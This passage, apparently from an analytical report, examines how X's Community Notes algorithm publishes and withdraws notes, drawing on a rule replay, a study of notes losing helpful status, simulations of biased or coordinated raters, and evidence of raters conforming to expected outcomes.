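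In the replay, 34.1% of the additions that the rule published before their status became final no longer met its conditions by then. Rechecking them would have left 22,351 additional notes, with 91.0% helpful ratings, about the same as the 90.8% for X's own publications. Removing the fourth condition would have added 139,019 notes instead of 35,945, but the helpful share would have fallen to 82.7%. One possible opposing rating therefore greatly affects which notes qualify.

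Notes added by the rule had a median of 50 ratings, so the results are better evidence about notes that attract dozens of ratings than about those that get only eight or ten. The rule also makes it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published, but harder for them to suppress one.

X has since changed how it treats notes with few ratings. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticism of slow publication led X to announce a new scoring pilot in November 2025. This appears to be the "Gaussian scorer", which Laprevotte says entered production on 10 November. It can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has first scored them, so a note that falls short in the worked example may still appear.

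X's results in the replay include this scorer's decisions, although the scorer had little time to act on the newest notes. Laprevotte also reconstructed the Gaussian scorer and lowered its threshold until it added as many notes as the precedent rule. This time, the notes that only the scorer added did better than those that only the rule added, by 2.1 points (95% interval 0.2 to 4.0). Few of the latter had enough random ratings for this comparison, so it is weak evidence for either method.

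### Notes that lose their status

X recalculates each note's score every hour, and a published note can disappear if new ratings push its score below the threshold. After two weeks, its status becomes permanent. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status.

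The notes that disappeared had an average of 201 ratings, compared with 175 for those that stayed, so a lack of ratings does not explain why they disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to.

Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Ratings per 15 minutes rose by 39% when a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Chuai and colleagues compared raters' past judgements with those of the note's author. After display, people who usually agreed with the author became more supportive, while people who usually disagreed became more negative. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 8% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display.

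When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without this group's later ratings, the estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. They conclude that polarised rating, more than poor quality, causes notes to disappear. The rerun only partly supports this conclusion, because removing mostly negative ratings will usually raise a score, whether or not the ratings were justified. The algorithm also depends on raters who disagree with the author to show that a note has broad appeal.

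Chance probably plays a part as well. X publishes a note soon after its score first crosses the threshold, which is more likely when recent ratings have been unusually favourable. Some notes would then fall back below the threshold even if the same kinds of people kept rating them. The 30.2% therefore combines sampling error with a real change in the raters, and the study does not separate the two.

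### Biased raters

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes, so Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated notes and raters. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings distributed as unevenly as on X. The average note had 92 ratings, but more than 99% of the possible ratings were missing. The algorithm left about 40% of the helpful notes unpublished under favourable conditions, and over 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency.

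The two simulations differ in their missing ratings and also in the true helpfulness of notes, which varied more in the second. Still, the contrast suggests that a high average number of ratings does not guarantee accurate scores when most notes have far fewer than the average and different people rate different notes.

In simulations, a fairly small minority of raters who consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful could stop the algorithm from publishing most of the notes they opposed. The filter for unreliable raters removed them while they were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings matched the outcomes and the filter no longer removed them. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not solve this problem. The simulated raters followed simple rules, so the size of the minority needed on X could be quite different.

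Filters of this kind may also change the ratings that honest contributors give. In September 2022, the programme introduced a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained on that side moved closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoint matched the note's fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

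Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people choose the rating they expect to win. The public roll-out of notes later that year could also have changed how people rated, so the timing alone doesn't prove the cause. If the conformity explanation is right, ratings from different people are less independent than they appear, so 50 ratings on a note provide less evidence than 50 independent judgements would.
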